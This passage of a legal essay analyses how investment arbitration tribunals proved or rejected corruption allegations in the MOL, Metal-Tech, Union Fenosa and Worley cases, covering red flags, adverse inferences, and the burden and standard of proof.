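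The tribunal accepted that an unreliable witness sometimes tells the truth, so it looked for evidence to corroborate Ježić's account. Croatia produced bank statements and consultancy agreements, but could not show that the money Ježić's side received came from MOL or was meant for Sanader. The tribunal did not adopt the explanation that the payments were for lobbying over an oil pipeline, but it could not rule it out. Former ministers who might have said that Sanader forced through the agreements with MOL did not testify, and what several of them had told the criminal court contradicted Croatia's case. The tribunal concluded that nothing apart from Ježić's word allowed it to find, even on the balance of probabilities, that the money was intended for Sanader.

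Croatia also asked the tribunal to draw adverse inferences from MOL's failure to explain the payments. The tribunal was willing to do so only if Croatia first connected MOL to Sanader. It also refused to shift the burden of proof, because MOL, unlike Metal-Tech, had not admitted making the payments in question.

MOL had also brought its own treaty claim, decided in ICSID's *MOL Hungarian Oil and Gas Company Plc v. Republic of Croatia* (2022). That tribunal did not find the bribe proved either, apparently because it too considered Ježić unreliable, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *MOL v Croatia Saga* (2023). In the meantime, Croatia's Constitutional Court had quashed Sanader's first conviction, but a Zagreb court convicted him again in 2019 and the Supreme Court upheld that verdict in 2021. Judges applying a criminal standard therefore found the bribe proved, while arbitrators applying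 a lower one did not. The difference must lie mainly in how they assessed the evidence, especially Ježić's credibility, so no choice of standard would have removed it.

The tribunal in the contract case suspected that the rival standards would rarely, if ever, lead to different outcomes. That is plausible when the evidence is as weak as EDF's or as strong as the confession in *World Duty Free*, but less so in a close case, where the standard could decide the result.

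### The World Bank's written rule

The World Bank has avoided much of this argument by putting its standard in writing. Its Sanctions Board hears cases against contractors accused of corruption in Bank-financed projects. Kantor, a former board member, describes the procedure the Bank adopted in 2016. Under paragraph 8.02(b), the Bank's investigators must first show, on all the relevant evidence, that misconduct is more likely than not. If they succeed, the burden shifts to the contractor to show, by the same standard, that its conduct was not misconduct. Under paragraph 7.01, the board may infer purpose, intent or knowledge from circumstantial evidence and is not bound by formal rules of evidence.

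This shift is milder than the one some lawyers want in arbitration, because the Bank's investigators must first show that misconduct is more likely than not. If the contractor's answer then leaves the evidence evenly balanced, the contractor still loses, whereas in ordinary civil litigation it would win. When the evidence is not evenly balanced, the shift should seldom change the result, although it gives the contractor a strong reason to produce its records.

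The Bank also differs from an arbitral tribunal. Its investigators can often inspect a contractor's books under audit rights in its procurement rules, while the contractor has no general right to see the Bank's documents. The main penalty is exclusion from future Bank-financed work, which protects public money but does not decide whether a government must compensate an investor. Exclusion can still ruin a company, and innocent employees can lose their jobs. The Bank has nevertheless accepted the ordinary standard of proof, so severe consequences do not by themselves make that standard unworkable.

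Arbitration has no equivalent rule, and the record to 2024 shows no steady movement away from *EDF*. Tribunals in the Laos cases of 2019 looked for an intermediate standard, and Kantor still saw no consensus in 2022. In its 2024 study of red flags, the ICC assumed a civil standard of proof but left the details and the burden of proof to an annex to its task force's report.

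## Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan (2013): a finding built from red flags

In *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. The Republic of Uzbekistan* (2013), the company's chairman admitted that it had paid consultants about $4 million but never admitted a bribe, so the ICSID tribunal had to infer what the money was for. The case is therefore a better guide to proof by red flags than *World Duty Free*, in which the man who paid the bribe described it. The tribunal also examined the recipients separately, finding bribery for two and rejecting the allegation for a third, so a reader can compare which evidence persuaded the tribunal and which did not.

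### The plant and the consultants

Metal-Tech made metal products, including some from molybdenum, which strengthens steel. In the late 1990s, one state-owned company mined molybdenum in Uzbekistan and another did most of the processing. The ore concentrate was too poor to export, and the processing company was running at 15–20% of capacity. Metal-Tech offered technology, foreign buyers and part of the money for a new plant. In January 2000, the Cabinet of Ministers approved a joint venture called Uzmetal, half owned by Metal-Tech and half by the two state companies. Uzmetal had the right to process everything containing molybdenum that the mining company produced.

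According to the background facts in the ICSID award, the plant opened in October 2002 and Uzmetal made a profit in 2005. In June 2006 prosecutors opened a criminal case over Uzmetal's management, and in July the Cabinet cancelled the company's right to the raw material. The processing company then sued Uzmetal over unpaid dividends and pushed it into bankruptcy, and the two state companies ended up with its assets. Metal-Tech said that Uzbekistan had taken its investment without compensation. Uzbekistan replied that Metal-Tech had broken its promises and had used lies and corruption to get the project approved.

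Three Uzbek men had worked for Metal-Tech as consultants. Igor Chijenok had been an official in the president's office, Uygur Sultanov was the prime minister's brother, and Victor Mikhailov came from the pharmaceutical business. Metal-Tech had contracts with each of them and with MPC, a Swiss company in which the three men held a stake through an offshore company. A fourth man, Ibragimov, had represented Metal-Tech in the early negotiations and had his own agreement with Metal-Tech.

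### The chairman's testimony

Corruption was only one of many complaints in Uzbekistan's written case. In November 2011, two months before the hearing, Uzbekistan told the tribunal that Uzbek prosecutors were investigating kickbacks at several joint ventures, including Uzmetal, and asked for a postponement. The tribunal refused but ordered Metal-Tech to search for records of any payment to an official since 1994.

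Ariel Rosenberg, Metal-Tech's chairman, chief executive and majority shareholder, testified in January 2012. Metal-Tech's 2005 prospectus had described the consultants' work as helping to run the venture and to produce and deliver its goods. When questioned about the prospectus, Rosenberg conceded that the company had paid them for other services, and put the total at about $4 million between 2001 and 2007. He added that their 2005 agreement had replaced earlier ones going back to 1998. In closing, Metal-Tech's lawyers compared the consultants to Washington lobbyists. They said the company had mainly paid for access to officials and, "quite frankly, for their ability to influence those Government officials".

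All of this was new to the arbitrators. Metal-Tech later produced a payment schedule correcting the figures to about $3.5 million for the three consultants and another $900,000 for Ibragimov.

### What the tribunal asked for, and what it got

Article 43 of the ICSID Convention lets a tribunal call for evidence on its own initiative, and the arbitrators considered it their duty to find out why Metal-Tech had paid so much. In February they ordered it to produce the consulting contracts, the invoices and a list of payments. Metal-Tech offered to hand over the individual contracts with the names blacked out. The tribunal rejected this in March because Uzbekistan could not establish its defence without matching each consultant to a service, though it let Metal-Tech withhold bank account numbers. In April the tribunal asked Metal-Tech to state which consultant had earned each payment, what he had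 done and when, and to provide documents from the time and a new statement from Rosenberg. It held a second hearing in May.

Metal-Tech said it could not provide this information because the invoices did not list specific services, many records had stayed in Uzbekistan, and it had dealt with the consultants mostly by fax and telephone. The arbitrators did not accept these excuses. The contracts required the consultants to report to Metal-Tech in Israel, so there was no reason for the records to be in Uzbekistan. Some contracts also provided for visits to Israel and attendance at management meetings, which should have left expense claims or minutes. Metal-Tech had also been able to produce old faxes about rhenium, a by-product it said it had no duty to collect.

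The documents Metal-Tech did produce did little to support its case. Rosenberg admitted that a 1998 letter about a feasibility study concerned a different project. Metal-Tech offered another letter as proof of marketing work, but it was about a possible sale of the state processing company to an Afghan firm. Metal-Tech called no witness on this subject except Rosenberg, although its former chief executive had signed the contracts and met the consultants several times a year. Metal-Tech said people were afraid to testify against Uzbekistan. The tribunal replied that it could have arranged protection and that none of the missing witnesses lived in Uzbekistan.

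From this the tribunal inferred that the consultants had performed "no services, or at least no legitimate services" when the investment began. It cited the International Bar Association's rule on adverse inferences. A tribunal usually draws such an inference when it thinks a party is withholding evidence, but this one said it did not believe Metal-Tech was doing so and had no doubt that the company had done all it could to find evidence. It reasoned that if the consultants had really done $3.5 million worth of work, a thorough search would have turned up some trace of it. This argument is strong for feasibility studies and market research, which normally produce documents, but weaker for introductions and telephone calls, especially when some of them were 14 years old.

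Lawyers disagree about whether arbitrators should take the lead in this way. *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. Republic of Uzbekistan (ICSID)* (2015), a note in the journal *International Legal Materials*, cites Anna Jouravleva, who argued that the tribunal's approach "might do more harm than good" and that such inquiries can inadvertently perpetuate corruption. It also cites Michael Hwang and Kevin Lim, who warn that arbitrators may become unwitting accessories to corruption if they are not vigilant. Wolters Kluwer's *Proving Corruption in Arbitration* recommends the approach as guidance for future cases. Jouravleva's objection seems weaker here than it would if neither party had mentioned bribery. Uzbekistan had already alleged corruption, so the tribunal was gathering evidence on an issue before it, and Metal-Tech could respond in two rounds of written evidence and a second hearing.

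### Six facts about the payments

In paragraphs 197–227 the tribunal set out the facts that it considered decisive. Apart from the admitted payments themselves, there were six.

The tribunal first considered the size of the payments. The three consultants received about seven times Metal-Tech's initial contribution of $500,000, and nearly 20% of the project's total value of $19.4 million. Metal-Tech said that it later contributed another $2 million, but even then it would have spent more on consultants than on its own share of the capital. The tribunal also compared the payments with local wages. Mikhailov earned less than $100 a month at Uzmetal, while Metal-Tech paid him a monthly "bonus" of $5,000, and the other two received similar bonuses. This comparison is less telling than the one with the size of the project, because a low local salary does not show what a well-connected adviser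 would charge a foreign company.

The consultants could also be paid without showing that they had done any work. Rosenberg testified that Metal-Tech had not asked for proof of services, because the contracts did not require it.

The consultants also lacked relevant qualifications. Chijenok had handled personnel matters in the president's office. Sultanov was a retired police colonel who had not held a job since 1992. Rosenberg said that Sultanov had traded in molybdenum, but admitted that he had only heard this from others. Mikhailov had advised a German drug company and was running the local office of another German firm when he started with Metal-Tech.

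The fourth fact was the first written contract with MPC, from December 2000, under which Metal-Tech paid about $2.4 million. According to the contract, MPC had "fully participated" in preparing the feasibility studies for the plant. But the studies listed the people who had prepared them, and none of the consultants was included. Metal-Tech had to pay MPC whenever Uzmetal repaid part of its loans, whether or not MPC had done anything, and both sides had to keep the arrangement secret. The tribunal concluded that the contract was a sham designed to hide the real relationship.

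The fifth red flag was the route of the money. The tribunal calculated that more than 92% of the payments to the consultants went through companies, although the sums it lists elsewhere give a slightly lower percentage. MPC's Swiss address belonged to a firm that provides addresses for companies. The three consultants had founded a British Virgin Islands company that owned 45% of MPC. Later payments went to a second company there, Lacey International. Rosenberg said that Switzerland was "a safe place to work", but this does not explain why three Uzbeks advising an Israeli company on a plant in Uzbekistan needed to be paid in Switzerland.

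The final red flag was the consultants' ties to officials. Chijenok had been an official himself, and Sultanov's brother was the minister responsible for overseeing the project. The tribunal found it significant that Metal-Tech made its last payments to MPC and Lacey in April 2006, the month the president dismissed Sultanov's brother from the government. The timing may be partly coincidence, since the payments to MPC depended on when Uzmetal made its loan repayments.

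The six facts overlap considerably. The arbitrators called the contract a sham largely because the consultants were unqualified and had no work to show for the money, and they had already listed both points separately.

### The legality requirement and the promise of 1998

Uzbekistan argued that "implemented", the word used in the treaty's legality requirement, covered running an investment as well as making it. The tribunal decided it covered only making the investment, partly because another article referred to "the day the current investment was implemented", which has to mean a single point in time. IISD notes that this leaves open what would happen to an investor who began paying bribes after making the investment.

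Metal-Tech tried to avoid the legality requirement through the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause, in which Uzbekistan promised to treat Israeli investors no worse than investors from any other country. Uzbekistan's treaty with Greece had no express legality requirement. The tribunal replied that an investment has to meet the treaty's own definition before the investor can use the clause to claim better terms from another treaty. The arbitrators also thought that an investor should not lose its protection over trivial offences, but they had no doubt that corruption was serious enough. Metal-Tech had conceded at the hearing that specific and credible evidence of corruption would be relevant to jurisdiction.

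The tribunal limited the requirement to the start of the investment, which gave Metal-Tech its best argument about dates. The Cabinet approved Uzmetal in January 2000, but the consultants received their first payment in 2001, so the payments could count only if Metal-Tech had promised them before the approval.

The tribunal found that Metal-Tech had made such a promise as early as 1998, relying mainly on testimony from Rosenberg. He said that the consultants came up with the idea for the venture, played a substantial part in arranging the deal, and received money after 2001 for work done in earlier years. He also said that all of the money "was agreed to up front". Metal-Tech objected that MPC's fees depended on Uzmetal repaying its loans, which did not look like payment for a government approval. But a promise of payment can depend on the venture succeeding, and Rosenberg had said that the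 early agreements did.

Mikhailov gave more damaging evidence. He testified that in mid-1998 Metal-Tech agreed to pay about $3 million if the consultants could arrange a guarantee that its investment would be protected. But Uzbekistan had imprisoned him since July 2011. A court sentenced him on other charges four days after the tribunal invited Uzbekistan to rebut Rosenberg, and he admitted hoping that his testimony would shorten his sentence. He had not mentioned corruption in either of his earlier statements. The tribunal refused to rely on him for any disputed fact and noted his evidence only where it agreed with other evidence. Such unreliable testimony adds very little even when it agrees with other evidence, but Rosenberg's own words were enough to support the finding.

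### From the payments to the bribery offence

The Uzbek Criminal Code prohibits taking bribes, giving them and acting as an intermediary. In paragraph 289, the tribunal derived three rules from these provisions. It is illegal to give or promise an official something of value, directly or through an intermediary, in exchange for something the official must or could do. It is also illegal to enrich someone else, such as a relative, to induce an official to act. The payment is illegal whether it comes before or after the official acts. The tribunal drew partly on commentaries that Uzbekistan had filed late and that Metal-Tech dismissed as academic works. But Metal-Tech offered no contrary authority, and the tribunal thought that modern legal systems largely agreed on these points.

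The tribunal mentioned red flags by name only after this, in paragraph 293. It quoted a list by Lord Woolf, a former Chief Justice of England and Wales, from a 2008 report on business ethics at the arms company BAE Systems. The list included inexperienced advisers and unusually high commissions. The tribunal said many of these flags were present but did not count or weigh them.

Metal-Tech objected that such lists appeared only after the events. The tribunal answered in a footnote that the lists collect factors any adjudicator with common sense would consider, "whether now or in 1998". This answer is good because the tribunal was using the flags to work out what the payments were for, not to judge Metal-Tech's compliance checks. The list was probably not essential to the finding, although IISD describes the finding as an application of it. The tribunal had already set out its six facts, and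 it decided the case by applying them to each man.

Chijenok was the easier case because he was an official. He left the president's office in mid-2000 and joined MPC's Tashkent office three days later. Rosenberg had testified in January that he met all three consultants in about 1998, but in May he said he had not met Chijenok until 2003. He had no documents to support the change, and the tribunal preferred his first answer. Company records supported that answer too. They named Chijenok as a founder of the offshore company the three men set up in 1998, although the document naming the founders dated from 2009.

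Metal-Tech argued that Chijenok dealt with low-level personnel matters and had no power to approve the project. The tribunal held that this made no difference, because paying an official to use his position is enough. It had found no other plausible reason for the payments, so it concluded that Metal-Tech had paid him to use his position to help establish the investment. It did not identify anything he did in return, but under guidance from the Uzbek Supreme Court, bribery does not depend on whether the official does what he was paid to do.

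The case against Sultanov required more inference, because he was not an official and nobody showed that any of the money reached his brother, the prime minister. The tribunal relied partly on the order of events. In 1997 the president's office asked the prime minister for his opinion of Metal-Tech's proposal, and in 1998 Metal-Tech hired Sultanov. In 1999 Metal-Tech asked the prime minister to settle a difficulty with the state mining company, and in January 2000 the Cabinet put the prime minister in charge of monitoring the project. Rosenberg said that Sultanov "could open many doors for us". The tribunal held that it was enough that Metal-Tech had paid Sultanov to use his family relations to further the investment.

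This is the weakest step in the award. The tribunal's rule on relatives requires an intention to induce the official to act. That intention is a reasonable inference, since the family connection was worth money mainly because of what the prime minister might do. But Metal-Tech argued that the prime minister also had to know of and approve the payments, and the tribunal made no finding that he did. One of the commentaries it quoted refers to money that goes to relatives with the official's permission, and treats a bribe that the official never accepts as attempted bribery. The evidence may therefore have proved only an attempt, a distinction the tribunal addressed only in a footnote. An attempt is also a crime in Uzbekistan, so the result would probably have been the same.

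Uzbekistan failed to prove its allegation about Ibragimov, even though his case had several of the same red flags. He received $900,000, which the tribunal thought high for the work. His written contract did not specify his services, and much of the money went to foreign companies, some linked to those the consultants used. But minutes and letters from 1998 and 1999 showed him representing Metal-Tech in the negotiations, and he ran Uzmetal for its first two years. Metal-Tech had disclosed his agreement in its prospectus, and Uzbekistan did not allege that he had connections to officials. In January, Uzbekistan had told the tribunal that it expected to find out where his money went, but it never did.

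| Recipient | Payments from Metal-Tech | Evidence of early services | Tie to government | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chijenok | $95,000, plus a share of about $3.3 million paid through companies | None accepted | Official in the president's office | Bribery |
| Sultanov | $95,000, plus a share of the same money | None accepted | Brother of the prime minister | Bribery |
| Mikhailov | $105,000, plus a share of the same money | None accepted | None found | Not examined |
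| Ibragimov | $900,000 | Minutes, letters and his post at Uzmetal | None alleged | Bribery not shown |

Mikhailov had almost every red flag except a tie to an official, so his case would have tested whether corruption could be inferred without one. But Uzbekistan, which had called him as a witness, never developed an allegation about him, so the tribunal did not consider the question.

### Reasonable certainty

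The parties disagreed about the burden and standard of proof. Metal-Tech, citing *EDF*, said that Uzbekistan had to prove corruption by "clear and convincing evidence or more". Uzbekistan said that Metal-Tech had to prove the facts that gave the tribunal jurisdiction, and so had to show that its payments were honest. As a fallback, Uzbekistan argued that some tribunals had accepted proof that serious illegality was more likely than not.

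The ICSID tribunal began in paragraph 237 with the general rule that each party must prove the facts on which it relies. It noted that the treaty had no rules on presumptions or on shifting the burden of proof, which left it relatively free to decide what proof of corruption required. It called the parties' debate "an interesting one" but said it could decide the case without settling it, because Metal-Tech itself had revealed the payments and the tribunal had then asked for an explanation. In paragraph 243 it said it would determine whether corruption had been established "with reasonable certainty", and that circumstantial evidence could establish it.

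The arbitrators supported this approach by comparing the case with *World Duty Free*, where the decisive evidence had also come from the investor. The comparison only partly works, because Ali had explained the purpose of his payment, whereas Rosenberg insisted that the consultants had earned their money. The tribunal still had to decide how sure it needed to be that Rosenberg was wrong. It settled on "reasonable certainty", even though it had declined to discuss standards of proof.

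The tribunal did not define "reasonable certainty" or say how it relates to the balance of probabilities. "Certainty" suggests something stricter than "more likely than not", while "reasonable" may soften it. The arbitrators seem to have been very confident, since they called the conclusion about Sultanov "inescapable" and the one about Chijenok the only one possible. If they meant this, they would probably have reached the same result under Metal-Tech's preferred standard.

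### Did the tribunal reverse the burden of proof?

According to IISD, once the tribunal asked Metal-Tech for evidence that it had not engaged in corruption, Metal-Tech had to prove its innocence. Wolters Kluwer accepts the tribunal's statement that the case did not depend on the burden of proof, but describes the reasoning much as IISD does. It says that the circumstances were enough to raise a presumption of bribery, which Metal-Tech failed to rebut.

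The disagreement comes partly from using "burden" in two senses. The legal burden decides evenly balanced cases, while a practical burden falls on any party once the evidence against it is strong enough that silence would probably lose the case. Metal-Tech had the practical burden after Rosenberg testified. The tribunal put great weight on Metal-Tech's failure to explain the payments, which no one else was in a position to explain.

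The legal burden seems to have stayed with Uzbekistan. When the tribunal refused to let Metal-Tech black out the consultants' names, it described what Uzbekistan would need to do to "sustain its corruption defence". Its treatment of Ibragimov is better evidence. Uzbekistan argued that the tribunal should conclude that money was for corrupting officials wherever there was no evidence of legitimate services. The tribunal rejected this as a "blanket assertion" in his case and held that Uzbekistan had shown no breach of the law, although it still had doubts about some of the payments. Those doubts might well have counted against Metal-Tech if it had carried the legal burden.

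Even so, the practical burden was heavy. The consultants' work was up to 14 years old by the time of the hearings, and the tribunal wanted details of each payment. An honest company with poor records could have struggled to provide them. The size of the admitted payments and who received them probably made the demand fair. Without those facts, ordering an investor to account for every consultant would come much closer to requiring it to disprove an accusation.

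### No jurisdiction, and shared costs

Because Metal-Tech had obtained its investment partly through bribery, the investment did not meet the treaty's definition. Uzbekistan had agreed to arbitrate only disputes about investments that met that definition, so the tribunal had no jurisdiction and did not need to consider transnational public policy. Metal-Tech's separate claims under Uzbek law also failed.

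The same reasoning defeated Uzbekistan's counterclaims, which sought compensation for lost revenue, unpaid taxes, unemployment and other harms that the state blamed on Metal-Tech's misconduct. The counterclaims also had to concern an investment as the treaty defined it, and by proving corruption Uzbekistan had shown that no such investment existed.

Like the arbitrators in *World Duty Free*, the tribunal was uneasy that a state could benefit from corruption it had taken part in, and it took this into account when it allocated costs. As the winner, Uzbekistan would normally have had a good case for recovering at least some of its expenses. The tribunal instead split the arbitration costs equally and left each side to pay its own lawyers, because the state's participation was "implicit in the very nature of corruption". It also noted that Metal-Tech had tried to keep costs down and Uzbekistan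 had not. Uzbekistan had spent about $8 million, against about $1.7 million for Metal-Tech, so the order was expensive for it, though the expense was small compared with the claim it avoided.

### How much depended on the admissions

Uzbekistan could have proved some of the red flags without Rosenberg. It knew from its own records who Chijenok and Sultanov were, company registers showed who was behind MPC, and Metal-Tech had disclosed in its prospectus that it used paid consultants. But the tribunal learned from Rosenberg how much the consultants received in total, that they started work in 1998, and that Metal-Tech knew Chijenok held an official position. Rosenberg also provided most of the evidence that Metal-Tech had promised the money before the Cabinet approved the project. Without that promise, the payments would have come after the investment began, and on the tribunal's reading of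 the treaty they would not have affected jurisdiction.

The failure of Metal-Tech's explanations mattered because it removed the innocent alternatives to corruption. Rosenberg first said the consultants were experienced molybdenum traders whose business Uzmetal had replaced, but later said only Sultanov had been in that trade. Two former heads of the state companies did not know of Sultanov's involvement in it, though both took office after 2000 and might not have known about earlier deals. Rosenberg also said Chijenok had advised on tax and insurance, but Chijenok had no known expertise in either.

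Lobbying was a more plausible explanation and would account for the lack of paperwork, but it was dangerous for Metal-Tech to offer. As the tribunal understood Uzbek law, it was bribery to pay a serving official to influence the government, or to pay the prime minister's brother to use his family connection. Metal-Tech's lawyers therefore came close to conceding the offence when they said the company had paid for influence over officials.

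The red flags would probably not have been enough without this help. Ibragimov's case also had large payments, a vague contract and foreign companies, but the tribunal found nothing illegal in it. Chijenok and Sultanov differed mainly in that they had ties to officials and nobody could show what legitimate work they had done. The second difference emerged only because the tribunal asked about their work and Metal-Tech could not answer. Even with the admissions, the case differed from *World Duty Free*. According to Wolters Kluwer, there was no evidence of how, when or where Metal-Tech had bribed anyone, so the corrupt purpose of the payments remained an inference.

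Rosenberg's openness hurt his company. The tribunal praised him as forthcoming but relied on his answers to dismiss the claim. A more guarded chairman might have said that he could not remember what the consultants were paid. The tribunal could still have ordered Metal-Tech to produce the contracts, and drawn an adverse inference if it refused. But its order to search for payments to officials, made a month before the hearing, had not revealed the $3.5 million, and the arbitrators learned what else to ask for only when Rosenberg testified.

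## Union Fenosa Gas v. Egypt (2018) and Worley v. Ecuador (2023): weighing red flags together

Egypt and Ecuador each accused an investor of corruption, but neither had the kind of admission that decided *World Duty Free* and badly damaged the investor's case in *Metal-Tech*. Both states had to rely largely on the investors' own faxes, emails and contracts. Egypt's accusation failed, and the tribunal ordered it to pay more than $2 billion, according to IISD's *Egypt found liable for the shut-down of an electricity plant*. Ecuador defeated the entire claim against it.

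### Egypt's gas and the local partner

In August 2000, an affiliate of the Spanish energy company Union Fenosa agreed to buy natural gas from Egypt's state petroleum company for at least 25 years. Union Fenosa Gas later took over the contract and spent about $1.3 billion on a plant at the port of Damietta to liquefy the gas for export. According to ICSID's *Award* (2018), the first cargo left in January 2005, and the company complained that Egypt supplied too little gas from 2006 onwards. It began an ICSID arbitration in 2014. In November 2015, more than 15 years after the signing, Egypt alleged in the arbitration that Union Fenosa had obtained the contract corruptly.

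Egypt alleged that Yehia El Komy, an Egyptian businessman trained as a geological engineer, was a friend of the petroleum minister, Sameh Fahmy, and that Union Fenosa had paid him to use the friendship. El Komy's family company, EATCO, became Union Fenosa's local partner in early 2000, took 40% of the company that would own the plant, and left the project in 2002. His fee is redacted in the public version of the award, but the tribunal wrote that one item of his compensation "dwarfed" the $2.87 million he had paid in as capital.

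Egypt relied on several other signs, and two of the three arbitrators accepted an innocent explanation for each:

| Sign | Majority's explanation |
|---|---|
| El Komy reported "initial approval" from the government in January 2000, before Union Fenosa had made a proposal | There was nothing definite to approve yet, so he could only have meant early support |
| Minutes from March 2000 discuss two drafts of an agreement, one treating EATCO as an agent and the other as an investor | The partners were still working out El Komy's role |
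| The payments were generous | He did some work, both sides expected a longer partnership, and arbitrators should not second-guess a business deal years later |
| Many of the contracts with him had confidentiality clauses | Such clauses are common in international business |
| The state company held no public tender | The Council of Ministers approved the draft contract, and the state company later amended it several times without objecting |
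| Union Fenosa changed its account of El Komy's role during the arbitration | Some reticence was understandable from a company accused of corruption |

Egypt made two further accusations, which all three arbitrators rejected. The American firm Halliburton had led the consortium that built the Damietta plant, and one of its executives later pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials. The tribunal assumed that the plant was among the projects involved but saw nothing to connect Union Fenosa with the bribes. Egypt also quoted a press interview in which Hussein Salem, a confidant of President Hosni Mubarak, hinted that he had helped send gas to Spain because Spain had given him citizenship. The tribunal found the remark disturbing, but there was no evidence that Salem had ever met anyone from Union Fenosa.

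### Why the majority found too few "dots"

The ICSID tribunal applied the balance of probabilities, citing *Libananco*, and said that circumstantial evidence of corruption is as good as direct evidence, so the standard of proof was not why Egypt lost.

The majority examined the documents one at a time (paras. 7.73–7.90) and repeatedly said that a document did not prove corruption "by itself". A single red flag hardly ever does, so this stage was unlikely to help Egypt. In paragraph 7.91 the majority considered the evidence as a whole and asked why Union Fenosa had wanted El Komy as a partner.

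El Komy received more money than he put in, so Union Fenosa did not choose him for his capital. It did not choose him for his expertise either, because he had never worked on liquefied gas, and the three oil and petrochemical ventures that the company had credited to him in January 2000 were all still plans. Union Fenosa said that the project was his idea and that he had brought it to the company. But its own witness testified that executives had discussed the project with the minister in late 1999, and the majority found that El Komy joined only afterwards. The remaining explanation was his access to officials. The majority concluded that Union Fenosa had chosen him primarily as a lobbyist and that he had influenced senior decision-makers, but not corruptly.

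The majority thought the influence was not corrupt because Egypt had not shown that El Komy paid or promised money to any decision-maker, had prosecuted nobody over the contract, and had made the accusation suspiciously late. The majority also noted that El Komy had worked openly as Union Fenosa's partner, whereas a secret influence peddler would have hidden the connection.

In paragraph 7.114 the majority compared proof by circumstantial evidence to joining up dots, and said that "there have first to be dots". It found too few, and added that "neutral black flags" outnumbered the red ones. It did not define black flags, but probably meant facts such as the confidentiality clauses, which appear in honest and corrupt deals alike. If so, it was wrong to count them against the red flags, because a neutral fact does not change the probability of bribery, and no number of them can cancel a fact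 that points towards it.

Green flags can do that, and the record contained some. One was El Komy's openness, and another was a July 2000 letter in which Fahmy told the prime minister that Egypt had got Union Fenosa to raise the maximum gas price by 25%. A minister bribed by the buyer would have had little reason to push for a higher price, unless he wanted the deal to look clean.

### Failure to prosecute as evidence

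Union Fenosa argued that a state that prosecutes no officials should lose the right to allege corruption. The tribunal did not go that far, but the majority treated the lack of prosecutions as evidence against corruption, since a state that believed its own accusation could have charged somebody.

How much this proves depends on who controlled the prosecutors. The government that had approved the contract stayed in power until the 2011 revolution and was unlikely to charge its own petroleum minister, so the absence of charges in those years means very little. After the revolution, Egyptian courts convicted El Komy twice for unrelated offences, including corruption. The authorities were already pursuing him and had access to the state's files, yet they did not charge him over Damietta. This is better evidence for Union Fenosa, although the time limit for a prosecution may have passed, as the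 company argued.

Investigations of El Komy and Fahmy over the gas contract apparently began in 2015, when the arbitration was already under way, and were still pending at the hearing in 2017. Prosecutions begun that late might not have helped Egypt much, because a tribunal may suspect that a state started them to help its defence. In *Metal-Tech*, the arbitrators refused to rely on a witness whom Uzbekistan had imprisoned. A prosecution is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a tribunal to find corruption. Kenya had apparently not prosecuted President Moi when the *World Duty Free* tribunal found that he had taken a bribe, while the conviction of Croatia's former prime minister did not persuade the arbitrators in the *MOL* cases. A failure to prosecute is weak evidence in most cases, and the majority probably gave it too much weight here.

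### The dissent

The third arbitrator, Mark Clodfelter, thought Egypt had proved its case against El Komy (*Dissenting Opinion of Mark Clodfelter*, 2018). He applied the same standard of proof as the majority but looked more closely at what El Komy had done for his money. The majority had credited El Komy and EATCO with helping on a feasibility study, studying possible sites, bringing in a Japanese contractor and negotiating with the port authority. Clodfelter found no trace of work on the feasibility study. Another consultant had made contact with the contractor, and the port documents showed only that El Komy had signed them. If El Komy had been as important as Union Fenosa said, his role should have been easy to prove.

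Clodfelter agreed that Egypt had the burden of proof throughout. But he thought the gap between El Komy's pay and his work was so large that Union Fenosa had to offer a credible explanation, and even the majority had rejected the one it gave. The majority then supplied its own explanation, lawful lobbying, although the company denied that El Komy had influenced anyone. Clodfelter objected that it was not the tribunal's job to supply one. He inferred that the money was for improper influence over officials.

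Clodfelter's dissent is more convincing than the majority about El Komy's work, but its last step is open to doubt. A company that has hired a well-connected lobbyist may lie about it because even lawful lobbying looks bad once someone has alleged corruption. The majority's theory therefore accounts for the false explanation about as well as Clodfelter's does.

The majority and Clodfelter also seem to have been looking for different things. The majority wanted evidence that someone had paid or promised a decision-maker a bribe. For Clodfelter it was enough that Union Fenosa had paid for improper influence, whether or not any official got a share, much as the *Metal-Tech* tribunal had reasoned about the prime minister's brother. The majority noted that obtaining a contract corruptly is a crime in Egypt but did not set out what the offence requires, even though those requirements might have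 decided the case.

### Worley's hospitality

Worley International Services, the American arm of an Australian engineering group, was the project manager for four oil and gas projects in Ecuador (Orellana and Jijón, 2024, *Worley International Services v. Ecuador*). Much of its work was on the Esmeraldas refinery, owned by the state oil company Petroecuador. In 2016 Ecuador stopped paying Worley after a scandal over bribes by Tecnazul, one of Worley's subcontractors. Worley brought a claim under the US-Ecuador investment treaty, arguing that Ecuador had found it "guilty by association". UNCTAD's *Worley v. Ecuador* records a claim of $141.3 million, while *Caso WorleyParsons* (Procuraduría General del Estado, 2023), a statement from Ecuador's Attorney General, says the country avoided paying $198 million.

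Nobody disputed that Tecnazul had paid more than $1.2 million in bribes to Petroecuador employees who oversaw Worley's contracts. Ecuador still needed evidence against Worley itself. It found much of this in emails and expense reports, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2023) goes through them event by event:

- In late 2012, Worley and Tecnazul took Petroecuador officials to a Formula 1 race in Austin, Texas, where Worley had no office. Two of them brought their spouses. The trip cost more than $22,000, not counting Tecnazul's share.
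- In March 2013, Worley bought six tickets to a basketball game in San Antonio at the request of Álex Bravo, a Petroecuador official. Nobody from Worley attended.
- In April 2013, Bravo asked Worley to hire a former Petroecuador employee for $5,000 a month. The man was to report to Petroecuador. He was an economist, but Worley listed him as an electrical consultant.
- In September 2013, Worley spent about $1,200 on a birthday dinner for Petroecuador's general manager. Again, nobody from Worley was there.

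Worley said these were team-building events and business meetings. Its project director testified that the dinner was meant for senior officials to discuss risks to the refinery project, and that he had paid the bill and left before anyone arrived because he was tired. The emails made such explanations hard to believe. One Worley employee described the Formula 1 weekend as the "only thing we could come up with that they get charged up about". The tribunal also compared the weekend with an example in the US government's guide to its anti-bribery statute, in which a company flies officials and their spouses to Las Vegas, where it has no facilities. The government considers that an almost certain violation.

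Worley falsely recorded a trip to Miami as a visit about best practices and the Formula 1 weekend as team-building. Its own rules required a register of gifts to officials worth more than $200 a person, but it produced no entries for any of these events. The false descriptions are probably better evidence of a corrupt purpose than the sums involved, because a company that believes its hospitality is proper has little reason to disguise it.

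### From favours to contracts

In paragraph 469 the tribunal said that "all of the hallmarks of corruption" were present. It still had to decide what Worley wanted in return. Ecuador pointed to six additional contracts for the refinery that Petroecuador had awarded to Worley between 2012 and 2015 without competitive bidding. Bravo administered all six, and his superior, Carlos Pareja, signed the first five.

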